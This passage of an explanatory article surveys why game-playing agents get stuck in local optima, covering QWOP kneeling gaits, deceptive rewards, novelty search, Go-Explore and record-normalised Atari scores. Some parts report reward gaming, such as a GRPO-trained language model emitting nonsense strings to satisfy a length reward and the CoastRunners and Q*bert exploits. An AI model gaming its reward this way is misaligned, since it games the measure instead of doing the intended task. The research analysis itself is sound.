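| One key at a time, held for 150 ms | 43.90 | 1.83 |
| Any combination of keys, held for 150 ms | 34.92 | 20.42 |
| Any combination, held for a variable time | 1.32 | 0.72 |
| Separate presses, releases and pauses | 1.0 | 0.0 |

A fitness of 43.90 corresponds to about 19 metres in 45 seconds, if the runner stayed up throughout. At that pace the race would take four minutes, twice as long as it takes with Ray and colleagues' best gait. The comparison is slightly unfair because it compares an average over five trials with a single best gait.

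The code with the best result can't press two keys at once, and Jones and colleagues infer that this ability is relatively unimportant. That seems right for scooting, but the technique in Monoscopic's guide consists entirely of pressing keys in pairs. The restriction made the search small enough to succeed reliably, but it also excluded the fastest known way of running.

Some populations got stuck much earlier, before they had learned to kneel. When Jones and colleagues started with purely random runners, the best fitness stayed at about 1, whichever type of evolutionary algorithm they used. Many of these populations never produced a runner that travelled more than a metre before falling. Starting with the best of 50 or 250 random runners didn't help either.

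Ray and colleagues, by contrast, also tried the grid configuration with runners that had all crashed in their first test, and these improved as quickly as the carefully chosen ones. The treatment of falls may explain the difference. If a fall scores zero, a runner who stays upright and moves forward a few centimetres beats one who lunges a metre and crashes. Under the later function, the lunge scores 1 and wins, so the population fills with lungers. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways; for instance, Ray and colleagues mutated every child, while Jones and colleagues mutated 15 per cent.

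Choosing the starting runners from a pool of 1,000 gave an average best fitness of 25.14, compared with 34.92 for a pool of 500. Jones and colleagues suspect that the stricter selection trapped evolution in a local optimum. With five trials for each pool size and such large differences between trials, the gap could easily be due to chance. One complete failure and four good trials would produce a standard deviation of roughly 20, about what was observed.

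The grid algorithm, which Jones and colleagues also tested, reached 36.02 with a standard deviation of only 8.95. The average runner in its final populations scored 7.48, compared with 26.78 for the algorithm that replaced a few runners at a time, so the best runner had not yet taken over the grid. Even with this extra variety, no runner learned to stride. The successful ones dropped to one knee or spread their legs wide and then kicked themselves forward.

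### What striding would have scored

Three hypothetical runners, each moving at a constant speed, illustrate what the two fitness functions reward. A scooter finishes in 2 minutes, a clumsy strider falls at 30 metres after 20 seconds, and a skilled strider finishes in 48 seconds. The scores in the second column are based on an assumed 60-second limit, because Ray and colleagues state that limit only for testing the initial random runners.

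| Runner | Ray, no time limit | Ray, 60 seconds | Jones, no time limit | Jones, 45 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scooter | 100 | 50 | 150 | 87.5 |
| Clumsy strider | 0 | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Skilled strider | 100 | 100 | 225 | about 219 |

Without a time limit, Jones and colleagues' function gives the scooter $100 + 100/2 = 150$ points, the clumsy strider $30 + 30/(1/3) = 120$ and the skilled strider $100 + 100/0.8 = 225$. After 45 seconds, the scooter has covered only 37.5 metres and the skilled strider 93.75, so their scores in the last column are lower.

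Skilled striding scores highest under the function of Jones and colleagues with either limit, so their kneeling runners are a search failure if the intended objective is a fast race. If the objective is only to finish, a scooter who finishes has achieved it. Jones and colleagues put Roshan Ramachandra's human record at 67 seconds, while Ray and colleagues put it at 51, although both cite the same Guinness World Records page. The discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion, because even a strider who took 67 seconds would score about 190, well above the scooter's 150.

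The case of Ray and colleagues is less clear because, without a time limit, the scooter and the skilled strider both score 100. Selection therefore does not favor striding, and scooting scores higher on average because even a good strider sometimes falls. The fitness function would then be partly responsible for the scooting.

A time limit of less than two minutes changes this by stopping the scooter before the finish. Ray and colleagues probably used such a limit, since they report fitness in metres per minute and write that their fitness function "also selects for speed". Distance selects for speed only when slow runners run out of time. The limit may have been longer than a minute, though, because 20 hours for 30 generations comes to 80 seconds per run, including restarts, if each generation took 30 runs.

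The functions also differ in how reliable a strider has to be. Suppose a strider finishes in 48 seconds with probability $p$ and otherwise falls at 30 metres. With the zero for falls and a 60-second limit, striding beats scooting if $100p > 50$, so the strider has to finish more than half the time. Under the later function without a limit, the condition is

$$225p + 120(1-p) > 150, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > 0.29$$

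With the 45-second limit that Jones and colleagues used, the strider outscores the scooter even if he never finishes. Anyone who runs at 90 metres per minute and passes the 10-metre mark scores at least 100, while the scooter scores 87.5.

This should have made it much easier for striding to evolve, so it's a little surprising that striding didn't appear. The obstacle was probably the first 10 metres. A sprinter who takes two good strides and falls at 3 metres scores 3 points and gets no credit for speed. Small improvements to a scooter raise its score right away, but a bad strider gains only a metre or two from them until he reaches 10 metres.

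The time limit also changes the role of the speed bonus. For runners who are still going after 45 seconds, $m$ is always 0.75, so those past the 10-metre mark all score $d + d/0.75$, or about 2.33 times the distance, and the bonus doesn't change their ranking. The runner who gets farthest in a fixed 45 seconds is also the fastest, so the complaint that distance alone ignores speed no longer applies. The bonus does raise the scores of fast runners who fall after 10 metres, but this is useful only once there are some.

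### Programs that watch the sprinter

Ray and colleagues expected feedback from the game to help, as did Jones and colleagues. Feedback makes striding possible in principle, but several programs that use it still make the runner kneel.

Hymel (2023), in *Teach an AI to play QWOP*, trained an agent with PPO on the four most recent screen images, so it could react to what the sprinter was doing. After more than six hours of training, it still scooted along the ground. It also struggled to get past a hurdle at 50 metres, which is harder for a runner on his knees.

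The GitHub project *qwop ai* used many parallel copies of the game to train a reinforcement-learning agent that chose a new action at every step. This agent also learned to kneel. The project's description calls this gait optimal and says its author had been "told" it was the best possible, but the human records contradict that claim.

The author wanted a better-looking gait and added a small bonus for keeping the knees off the ground. The agent then stayed upright but was much slower, which fits the idea that kneeling is a local optimum with worse behaviour around it. The bonus moved the agent off its knee by changing the score, but it brought the agent no closer to a fast stride and left it in a slower local optimum.

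Another project with almost the same name, *QWOP AI*, also produced a knee-scraper. It used one of the simplest reinforcement-learning methods and a small network that took the screen as input. Its author noticed that the pose is common in programs for QWOP and suggested sparse rewards or insufficient input as possible causes. The choice of actions may also have contributed. The network had five outputs, one for each key and one for doing nothing, so like the best code of Jones and colleagues, it had no single action for pressing W and O together.

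The best sign that feedback can help comes from an earlier student project by Brodman and Volstad, described by Ray and colleagues. The project used reinforcement learning in a simplified simulation of QWOP and gave the agent information about the speed of its limbs, its centre of mass and whether a foot was on the ground. Depending on the learning model, the agent learned either a stable shuffle or a faster, less stable gait that looked more like running. An agent that can sense its own body may therefore learn to run, but it may just as well settle for shuffling, since it still starts out unskilled and at that stage stays up longer on one knee.

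### Fifty races by an expert

Gizmodo's *An AI Was Taught to Play the World’s Hardest Video Game* (2021) describes several attempts by the engineer Wesley Liao to train an agent, which learned to stride after he showed it how. At first the agent only played by itself. Liao rewarded it for moving forward and gaining speed, and penalized it when its torso came too close to the ground. It learned to scrape along on its knees and finished the race, though slowly.

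Liao then recorded his own games, in which he tried to take longer strides, and had the agent learn from them. This helped a little, but the agent still didn't swing its legs up and forward to gain momentum, as advanced players do. Kurodo, one of the best QWOP players in the world, then supplied recordings of 50 expert races. The most successful training schedule was 25 hours of self-play, 15 hours of learning from Kurodo's races and another 25 hours of self-play. The agent's best time was 1 minute 8 seconds, good enough for the top ten. The human record was then 48 seconds.

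Demonstrations help with a local optimum because they change where the search starts. An agent that imitates a strider, even badly, no longer has to get from moving on one knee to striding through a series of falls. Self-play can then correct the errors, because small changes to a rough stride can improve it. Other methods, such as novelty search, escape a local optimum by rewarding new behaviour. A demonstration is more direct, but it needs someone who already knows the better behaviour. Its quality seems to matter too, since Liao's own races brought only a slight improvement. However, these accounts include no controlled comparison, and Kurodo's recordings came later in the work.

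Input's *AI can't beat the world's best human player at 'QWOP'* reported that Liao was confident that more training and a better reward could still bring the record. Less than a week later, a second agent beat the best human time, 48.34 seconds, set by the Japanese player gunmaneko. Gizmodo's *40 Hours of Training Was All an AI Needed* (2021) gave the agent's time as 47.34 seconds. The leaderboard accepts only human players, so the agent's time did not count there.

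The first agent's reward had included penalties for a low torso, moving the torso up and down, and bending the knees too much. Liao dropped these for the second agent and rewarded only forward speed. The penalties had discouraged kneeling, but the second agent no longer needed them because it learned from the first, which already knew how to stride. Keeping them could only have made it give up some speed for better posture, since a fast runner may need to bend its knees and bounce a little.

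Liao changed more than the reward, so the new reward can't be credited with the whole improvement. Techrecipe's *AI wins the 100m running game this time* identifies ACER as the first agent's learning algorithm, though Gizmodo took it for the agent's name. For the second agent, Liao switched to a version of DDQN, which estimates how much reward each action will lead to. The second agent also had a teacher and 40 further hours of practice. The teacher had taken 65 hours to train, so the total training time is closer to 105 hours than the 40 in the headline.

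These results also don't show that rewarding speed alone would have worked from the beginning, even though it can work well for an agent that already runs. An agent that can't yet stand up gains speed soonest by lunging or scooting, so removing the posture penalties at that stage would, if anything, have made kneeling more attractive.

### Rewarding speed step by step

The project *qwop-gym* turned QWOP into an environment for reinforcement learning and set out to beat the human record. Its agents receive 60 numbers at each step, giving the position, angle and velocity of 12 parts of the sprinter's body. If a step lasts a time $\tau$ and the sprinter moves forward at an average speed $v$ during it, the reward for the step is

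$$R = a\,v - b\,\tau$$

The first term rewards speed and the second penalizes time. The user can adjust $a$ directly, while $b$ is an adjustable time penalty divided by the number of frames per step. By default, a successful race adds 50 points at the end and a fall subtracts 10.

The first term appears to favour fast runners, but over a whole race it doesn't. If all steps last equally long, the sum of the rewards over a race of distance $s$ and duration $T$, leaving out the points for success or failure, is

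$$\sum R = \frac{a}{\tau}\,s - b\,T$$

A slow runner earns a smaller speed reward at each time step but takes more time steps to cover the 100 metres. Without discounting, a scooter and a strider who both finish therefore earn about the same total speed reward, and only the time penalty separates them. Discounting would also favour the strider, because he collects his rewards sooner. If Liao's second agent was rewarded only for its speed at each time step, its incentive to hurry must have come from discounting or a time limit.

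QWOP's clock runs about ten times slower than a real one. The project lists the human record as 4.6 seconds of game time, which took 45.53 seconds of real time. A scooter who takes two real minutes would finish in about 12 seconds of game time. If the formula counts time in game seconds, the default penalty of 10 points per second deducts about 75 more points from the scooter than from the record holder. That difference is larger than the whole bonus for finishing, so the reward would clearly favour striding.

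The best agent used QR-DQN, a method that estimates a range of possible returns for each action, and finished in 5.3 game seconds after several hours of training. That is about 52 real seconds, much faster than any knee gait with a known time, and would have placed fifth on the human leaderboard. The project also tried imitating recorded play, but as a separate method with no stated connection to the best agent. If that agent learned without demonstrations, then exact information about the body and a time penalty can be enough to get a runner off its knee.

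The qwop-gym agent's 5.3 seconds is game time, so it can't be compared directly with Liao's 47.34 seconds, which is real time. In real time, Liao's agent was about five seconds faster. It took the lead from human players in 2021, but the human record is now 45.53 seconds, almost two seconds faster than Liao's agent.

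## Deceptive rewards and ways of escaping them

A deceptive reward has early gains that lead the search away from the best behaviour. In the running game QWOP, for example, every improvement at scooting on one knee raises the score without bringing the runner any closer to striding. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare this to a Chinese finger trap, where pulling the fingers apart looks like the direct way out, but the player has to push them together first.

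A small game with two paths shows how deceptive, sparse and wrong rewards differ. The designer wants the player to take the far path, where the coins are worth 5 points. The coins on the near path are worth 2, and a wall closes behind the player on either path. This reward is deceptive because a beginner earns its first points on the near path and then has a reason to keep going there. If the near path had no coins, the reward would be sparse. It wouldn't mislead the player, but it would give no guidance until the player happened to reach the far coins. If the near coins were worth 6 points, the reward would be wrong. Staying on the near path would then be a specification failure, and a better search would only make the player settle there sooner.

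Lehman and Stanley describe a deceptive objective as "actively pointing the wrong way", which fits the 2-point path. Their working definition is broader and includes any problem that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm fails to solve in a reasonable time. Since that also covers sparse rewards, the narrower sense is more useful for distinguishing deceptive rewards from sparse ones.

Whether a game is deceptive also depends on the program playing it. Anderson, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Deceptive Games* that a program that could try every possible sequence of actions would find the far path whatever lay on the near one. Real programs take shortcuts instead, and each shortcut fails on some games.

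### Games designed to mislead programs

Anderson and colleagues built their games around three such shortcuts. A greed trap catches programs that look only a little way ahead. A smoothness trap hides the best route among many fatal ones, which defeats programs that rely on good solutions lying near other good ones. A generality trap catches programs that learn a general rule from experience, because the game contains an important exception to that rule.

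The researchers ran 36 programs from a general game-playing competition ten times on each of 11 levels. These programs plan by trying out moves in a copy of the game before choosing one, rather than learning over many episodes. The table shows how many of the 360 runs on each level met the researchers' standard for good play.

| Level | What good play requires | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeceptiCoins 1 | Passing up the near coins for the richer path | 116 |
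| Flower | Letting a flower grow before picking it | 133 |
| Invest | Paying points now for a larger repayment later | 124 |
| SisterSaviour | Rescuing three hostages for 1 point each instead of killing them for 2, which makes it possible to defeat enemies worth 14 | 14 |
| DeceptiZelda 1 | Getting past dangerous spiders to an exit worth 10 points instead of 1 | 4 |
| WaferThinMints 1 | Eating nine mints for a point each and refusing the tenth, which is fatal | 235 |
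| WaferThinMints 2 | The same, then leaving through an exit | 48 |

No program did well in every game. IceLab, which came first overall, never succeeded in SisterSaviour or DeceptiZelda. In Butterflies, where a player scores more by letting some butterflies multiply before catching them, IceLab succeeded in two runs out of ten, while a plain greedy search, ranked 33rd, succeeded in nine. The greedy search also chose the richer path in all ten runs of DeceptiCoins 1, so a program's name is a poor guide to which deceptive games it will fail. Two programs that otherwise did reasonably well, bladerunner and AtheneAI, failed every run of WaferThinMints. Anderson and colleagues suspect that these programs had learned a general rule that mints are good.

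Some of the failures may reflect a difference between the objective a program was built for and the one used to judge it. Adding an exit to WaferThinMints cut the successes from 235 to 48, because most programs left as soon as they could win. A program built to rank a win above any number of points meets its own objective by leaving.

Anderson and colleagues also argue that sophisticated programs are easier to deceive because they rely on more assumptions. The evidence for this is weak. Six programs that usually place near the top of the competition came 2nd, 4th, 7th, 8th, 9th and 15th out of 36. This is a drop, but all six were still in the upper half.

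### The near path and the far path

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, tested agents that learn from experience on four of these games. They used A2C, a close relative of A3C, and trained five agents on each level for five million frames, with only the screen as input.

DeceptiCoins had levels of three sizes. On the smallest, the programs' average scores suggest that the near path was worth 2 points and the far path 5. A2C averaged 5.0 on that level, 3.79 on the middle one and 2.0 on the largest. Early in training on the largest level, A2C wandered between the two paths. It seemed to have learned that coins are good, but not that taking the first one would shut it in.

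A little arithmetic suggests why size matters. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent sets out for the far path, and $q$ the probability that it gets there once it has set out. If it collects nothing when it fails, its expected return is

$$J = 2(1-p) + 5pq$$

Trying for the far path is better only if $5q > 2$, so the agent's chance of success, $q$, must be above 40 per cent. Suppose a beginner makes each necessary move correctly with probability 0.8. If the far path is three moves away, $q$ is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, and trying for it earns 2.6 points on average. If it is ten moves away, $q$ is about 0.11 and trying earns 0.5. The beginner therefore learns to go right on the small level and left on the large one, although the coins are worth the same on both.

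Setting out less often makes the problem worse, because the agent then gains less from becoming better at the journey. Raising $q$ by a small amount increases $J$ by $5p$ times that amount, so at $p = 0.01$, raising $q$ from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.005 points. The wolf that ran into rocks had the same difficulty, since it gave up hunting before it was good at it.

Discounting is a less likely explanation. With a discount factor of 0.99, 5 points are worth less than 2 only if they arrive more than 91 steps later, and even the largest level was fairly small.

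In Flower, the agent's score fell as it learned. A flower's value grows from 0 to 10 points, and picking it restarts the growth. The untrained agent was slow, so the flowers had time to grow. As it found an efficient circuit and ran it faster, it picked them when they were worth less. The agent moved away from a better way of playing, which differs from being stuck at a local optimum. It averaged about 229 points, against 605 for a planning program based on A* search.

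The agent's behaviour in Invest gave the paper its title. In this game, three bankers take points and repay more after a delay. At first the agent bumped into all three by accident and scored fairly well. It then learned to avoid them, because each contact brought an immediate loss, and only later returned to the one with the shortest delay, who takes 3 points and returns 5 after 30 time steps. After handing over its points, it ran to a far corner, waited, and ran back for the repayment. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to B. F. Skinner's pigeons, which developed elaborate movements while a machine fed them at fixed times. The detour wasted time, but it took about as long as the repayment, so the agent could use its position as a clock. It averaged 70 points, more than five of the six planning programs in the comparison, though far below the 190 of the best.

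### Why stronger selection makes escape harder

An evolving population needs intermediate steps to get from the near path to the far one, and those steps score worse than staying on the near path. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) describes how, in a maze where fitness is closeness to the goal, selection removes the solutions that would have led there.

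Suppose everyone in a population takes the near path and scores 2. A mutant starts towards the far path and scores 1, and its line needs four more generations of mutations to score 5. Under roulette-wheel selection in proportion to fitness, members of the mutant's line average half as many offspring as the others in each generation, so after four generations the line is expected to be 1/16 of its original size. Squaring every score to strengthen selection reduces that to 1/256. If only the top 20 of 100 candidates reproduce, the mutant has no offspring.

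Designers use stronger selection because it speeds up progress when the reward leads toward the goal. But when the reward is deceptive, stronger selection removes the variety the population needs to escape dead ends.

Sharing experience can also keep learners from finding the best result. In *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation*, Nisioti, Mahaut and colleagues (2022) trained groups of ten reinforcement learners to combine elements into new ones. In one task, two lines of discovery each led to a dead end, and the best result came from combining elements from both. Groups in which everybody shared with everybody never found it, while groups in which pairs of learners occasionally exchanged members found it in 65 per cent of trials. Learners that shared nothing did comparably well, so the clearest finding is that complete sharing did harm. When there was only one path to follow, the amount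 of sharing made no significant difference to success.

### Rewarding whatever is new

If the score removes the intermediate steps, one remedy is to stop using it. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. The designer first chooses a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up. After each episode, the algorithm compares the new behaviour $x$ with the current population and with an archive of past behaviours, finds the $k$ most similar ones, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$, and calculates the average distance to them:

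$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \text{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

This novelty score replaces fitness. If it exceeds a threshold, the behaviour also enters the archive, so later candidates gain little by repeating it. The algorithm checks the real objective only to decide whether to stop. A dead end therefore earns a high score only for the first few candidates that reach it.

Lehman and Stanley tested this on a simulated robot that had to drive through a maze using distance sensors and a rough compass pointing to the goal. They used NEAT with the same settings throughout and changed only whether candidates were scored on fitness or novelty. Fitness measured how close the robot finished to the goal, and novelty was based on its final position. The hard maze had dead ends close to the goal, and the robot had to move far away from the goal before it could reach it. They ran each method 40 times,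 with up to 250,000 episodes per run.

| How NEAT scored candidates | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Random numbers | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Novelty of final position | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |

In the hard maze, rewarding closeness to the goal worked no better than assigning scores at random. Random scores weren't a solution either, so relaxing selection isn't enough by itself. On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 episodes on average, compared with 56,000 for a search that rewarded closeness. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) found the same pattern in other mazes. In the most deceptive one, rewarding closeness to the goal failed in all 100 runs.

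Novelty search depends on a description of behaviour, which the designer must supply because the game's reward doesn't. Final position works particularly well in a maze, because the number of places to end up is limited and the goal is one of them. In the coin game, final position would be useless if both paths led to the same exit, because it wouldn't distinguish between them. A richer description avoids this problem but gives the search many more ways to find behaviour that is different without being better. Lehman and Stanley recommend the method for deceptive problems in which the game itself limits what an agent can do and behaviour is easy to describe.

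Novelty search's advantage can also be small in a less deceptive game. *Evolving Mario to Maximize Coin Score Using Neat and Novelty*, a student project by Han and Han, used a simplified Mario game with hidden rooms worth 15 coins each, which Mario could enter only by ducking at the right spot. Players evolved for coins often found one room early and then abandoned it for a route with easier coins, even though visiting both rooms would have earned more. Novelty search usually found the first room sooner. But when the players' inputs included the type of the nearest coin source, the coin-based search came close to novelty search and sometimes did better. On the largest and hardest level, both methods collected about 48 per cent of the coins. Each setting had only ten runs, so the small differences don't mean much.

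### Keeping the best of every kind

Novelty search can discard a good player because its behaviour is no longer new. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, keeps both variety and quality. The designer chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. The algorithm picks a stored candidate at random, mutates a copy, runs the copy for an episode, and finds the grid cell that matches its behaviour. If the cell is empty, the algorithm stores the new candidate there. If the cell is occupied, it keeps whichever candidate has the higher score.

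In the platform level with Ada, Ben and Cleo, the features might be distance, in bands of ten metres, and coins, in four bands, which makes 40 cells. All three players would survive because they occupy different cells. A child of Ben's that gives up a few coins to jump the first pit would also survive, since it competes only with players that have covered a similar distance and collected a similar number of coins. If selection were based only on coins, it would lose to Ben.

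Deceptive rewards can still trap MAP-Elites if the grid uses the wrong features. If the key to a door lies far to the left and the grid records only distance, a player returning with the key shares a cell with players that have never found it, and a faster player without the key may replace it. Adding features helps, but six features with ten bands each already make a million cells. MAP-Elites therefore needs a designer to define the grid and enough episodes to fill it.

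### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore keeps a similar archive of situations in the game instead of ways of playing. In *First return, then explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2021) blame poor exploration on two faults. An agent can lose track of a promising place ("detachment"), or it can fail to get back there because it keeps trying random actions on the way ("derailment"). If a route takes 500 actions and each has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal error, the agent completes it only about once in 150 attempts.

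For Atari games, the method works as follows:

1. Shrink each screen to a coarse grey image, and treat screens that look the same at this resolution as one cell.
2. Pick a cell from the archive, with a preference for promising ones.
3. Restore the game to the saved state for that cell, so that getting there takes no skill.
4. Play 100 mostly repeated random actions.
5. Save every new cell, and replace an old entry if the new route to it scores higher or is shorter.

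The result is a recording of a good game, but replaying it may fail if anything changes. A second phase therefore trains a policy by reinforcement learning. The agent starts near the end of a recording, and the starting point moves a little earlier each time the agent can match the recorded score from there. The recordings serve the same purpose as Kurodo's races in QWOP, but no human has to play. During this phase and in the final test, the game sometimes repeats the previous action, so a memorised sequence isn't enough.

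Ecoffet and colleagues trained policies for 11 Atari games that were hard to explore or that programs still played worse than people. The policies beat the average human score in all 11. In Montezuma's Revenge they averaged 43,791 points, compared with 11,618 for the best earlier program. In Pitfall, where earlier programs had scored nothing under the same test conditions, they averaged 6,954.

A comparison on a simulated robot arm suggests that returning to cells matters more than how the cells are defined. The arm had to put an object on a shelf and received a reward only for success. Go-Explore reliably found solutions. A reinforcement learner that used the same definition of cells, but earned extra reward for reaching rarely visited ones, found no solutions in 50 times as many frames.

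Go-Explore needs saved states and a good definition of a cell. When Ecoffet and colleagues defined cells by room, position, level and keys, the average score rose from 43,791 to about 1.7 million in Montezuma's Revenge, above the human record, and from 6,954 to 102,571 in Pitfall. They also trained a version that returns to a cell by playing instead of restoring a saved state. With the same kind of hand-designed cells, it averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall. Its scores were still improving when training stopped, so the gap overstates the value of restoring the game by an unknown amount.

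### Tree search guided by uncertainty

GowU, the 2026 search by Mhammedi and Cohan that ran into the key loop in Montezuma's Revenge, does not use cells. It restarts failed copies of the game from the copy with the highest score or, if several are tied, from the one with the least familiar screen. It measures familiarity by training a neural network to predict the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The prediction error is small for screens like those the first network has trained on and large for new ones. If every copy in a group fails, GowU moves each one back a few saved states and tries again.

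An example in the paper explains why copying the survivors is so effective. At each of $D$ forks, one branch leads on and the other into a maze of dead ends. A lone random player takes every correct branch with probability $2^{-D}$. Suppose instead that a fraction $x$ of a large population is on the correct path. Half of these players take the next correct branch. Everyone on the path survives the step, but only a third of the players in the side branches do. After the survivors have replaced the dead, the fraction on the correct path is

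$$x' = \frac{x/2}{x + (1-x)/3}$$

If everyone starts on the path, this fraction falls towards a quarter but never below it. A fairly small population can therefore reach the end, because the dead ends remove the players who chose wrongly.

The table compares average scores. Go-Explore's figures come from the version without hand-designed cells.

| Game | Average human | Go-Explore policies | GowU, while exploring | GowU policies |
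|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 43,791 | 98,249 | 196,312 |
| Pitfall | 6,463 | 6,954 | 54,440 | 101,972 |
| Venture | 1,187 | 2,281 | 5,012 | 6,436 |

This almost equals what Go-Explore achieved with hand-designed cells in Pitfall, but is still far below it in Montezuma's Revenge. Finding good games took 400 to 600 million frames per run, and training policies to repeat them reliably took another 15 to 20 billion. When Mhammedi and Cohan replaced the measure of familiarity with a random choice among the surviving copies, the search never finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge.

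The researchers describe the results as free of domain-specific knowledge, which slightly overstates the case. The search has to restore saved states and detect when a copy has failed. In Pitfall, it also counts any loss of points as a death, and the researchers kept resetting the game's 20-minute timer during exploration.

GowU's rule for choosing winners suits sparse rewards better than deceptive ones. In the coin game, a copy that takes the near path has 2 points while the copies heading for the far path still have none. It becomes the winner, and the others soon restart from its position behind the wall. Nothing on the near path kills them, so the process that clears dead ends in the fork example doesn't help. Mhammedi and Cohan assume that any surviving copy can still make progress unless it is doomed to fail, and the wall breaks this assumption. Go-Explore would probably cope better,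 because it keeps the starting area in its archive and can return there after finding the 2 points. Nobody seems to have tried either method on DeceptiCoins.

Exploration rewards can be deceptive too. Anderson and colleagues note that someone could design a game that punishes curiosity, which would mislead a novelty search as easily as a nearby coin misleads a greedy player.

### Evolution and gradient-based learning

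It is still an open question whether evolution is more or less prone to exploits than reinforcement learning. The best-known cases include evolved agents, such as the ones in Q\*bert and Krull, and reinforcement learners, such as the boat in CoastRunners and the healing agents in Pokémon Red. These anecdotes can't show how often either method produces exploits, because nobody knows how many runs without exploits went unreported.

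The most direct recent comparison comes from language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, trained models with billions of weights using an evolution strategy much like the one of Salimans and colleagues, but with only 30 noisy copies per generation. In one experiment, they rewarded a model for short answers. If $y$ is the model's answer and $s$ the shortest correct one, the reward is

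$$R = -\,|\text{len}(y) - \text{len}(s)|$$

When the stored answer to "Name one primary color" is "Red", any three-character response earns the maximum reward. The reinforcement-learning method GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question, sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. It stopped when the researchers added a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model. The evolution strategy produced no nonsense in any of its runs, although it had no such penalty and earned similar rewards.

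Qiu and colleagues suggest that the reason is what each method improves. Reinforcement learning tries out random words one at a time, so it has many chances to hit on a single symbol that pays. An evolution strategy changes the weights and keeps each copy fixed for the whole answer. It then improves the average score of all the noisy copies around the current weights $\theta$:

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\big[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

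An exploit that works only for very particular weights fails in most of the copies and brings this average down.

But this protection weakens as the exploit's score rises. Suppose normal play scores 10 in every copy, while an exploit scores 12 when it works and 0 when it doesn't. The exploit has to work in more than 83 per cent of the copies to have a higher average score. If it scores 100 when it works, just over 10 per cent is enough. The blinking bug in Q\*bert had a higher average score than normal play despite usually failing, although its failures came from different starting moments instead of different weights.

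There are other reasons to doubt that the result carries over to games. The language model could already answer questions sensibly, and nonsense of the right length scored no higher than a correct answer, so the evolution strategy could earn the full reward by staying close to what the model already did. A game-playing agent usually starts with random weights and has no good behaviour to preserve, and the exploits that matter most in games earn more reward than playing as intended. The test also covered only one model and one reward, with four runs per setting.

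Another of the paper's experiments is more relevant to search failures. In Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, the smallest model solved 0.1 per cent of the problems before training. Reinforcement learning raised this to at most 0.5 per cent, and the evolution strategy raised it to 14.4 per cent. When the model had almost no correct answers to learn from, changing its weights directly seems to have found improvements that sampling different words did not.

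The choice of evolutionary algorithm may matter as much as the choice between evolution and gradients. The Q\*bert run that exploited the blinking bug used the simple strategy, which learns only from its best copies. No run using the strategy of Salimans and colleagues, which learns from all copies, came close to that score. However, three runs of each strategy are too few to show that this difference was the reason.

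Evolution might also avoid some traps that catch reinforcement learners. In Flower, a whole-episode score would have ranked the slower, higher-scoring picker above the faster one, so selection would not have favored speed. Bontrager and colleagues wanted to test neuroevolution on their games next. An advantage in Flower would be little evidence of one in DeceptiCoins, where the near path also gives a beginner the higher total.

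## Why agents miss the best known solutions

A search that escapes one dead end can still stop far short of the best known solution to a game, which is the best result on record by any human or program. Better play may be possible, but because someone has achieved this result, it is a lower bound on what a very good player can do.

### A stricter yardstick than average play

Most Atari papers use a much easier standard. According to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the usual reference is the score of a human who has had two hours with the game. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists these scores, which date from 2015. In Breakout, the human scores 30.5 points and random play scores 1.7. Chrabaszcz and colleagues' Breakout agent averaged about 106, even though it often lost the ball early. The usual scale sets random play at 0 and the human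 reference at 100 per cent, so that agent scores about 360 per cent.

A record is also the best of many attempts, while researchers mostly report an agent's average. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for instance, averages the scores from the last tenth of training. One player's best result can be far better than an equally skilled player's average. If lap times followed a bell curve with a mean of 25 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.3, the best of 100 laps would be about 24.2 seconds and the best of a million about 23.5. This exaggerates the effect because real lap times can't fall below some minimum, but part of any gap between an agent's average and a human record comes from luck and the number of attempts.

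News reports also often judge agents by an easier standard than the best known solution. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, compares the agent's 23.7 hours with the 27.3 hours an average player needs. The result is impressive for a program that works only from the screen, but the comparison doesn't show how close the agent came to the fastest known playthrough.

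### Atari agents against world records

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, collected human world records for 58 Atari games. If $a$ is the agent's score, $r$ the score of random play and $w$ the world record, their measure is

$$\text{record-normalised score} = \frac{a - r}{w - r}$$

They also removed the usual limit of 5 or 30 minutes per episode, because people had set the records over several hours of play. In their benchmark an episode ends at game over, after 100 hours, or after five minutes without any reward. The five-minute rule deals with emulator bugs. BattleZone, for example, sometimes froze so completely that 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the episode.

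Rainbow, a reinforcement-learning method, had a median score of about 200 per cent on the old human scale but only 4.2 per cent on the new one. The table gives the results for Rainbow-IQN, a stronger version that Toromanoff and colleagues trained under their own, stricter rules.

| Time limit when scoring | Median | Mean | Games above the human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.61% | 17.62% | 0 |
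| 30 minutes | 2.81% | 20.18% | 1 |
| None | 3.13% | 30.89% | 4 |

In half of the games, then, the agent got at most about 3 per cent of the way from random play to the record.

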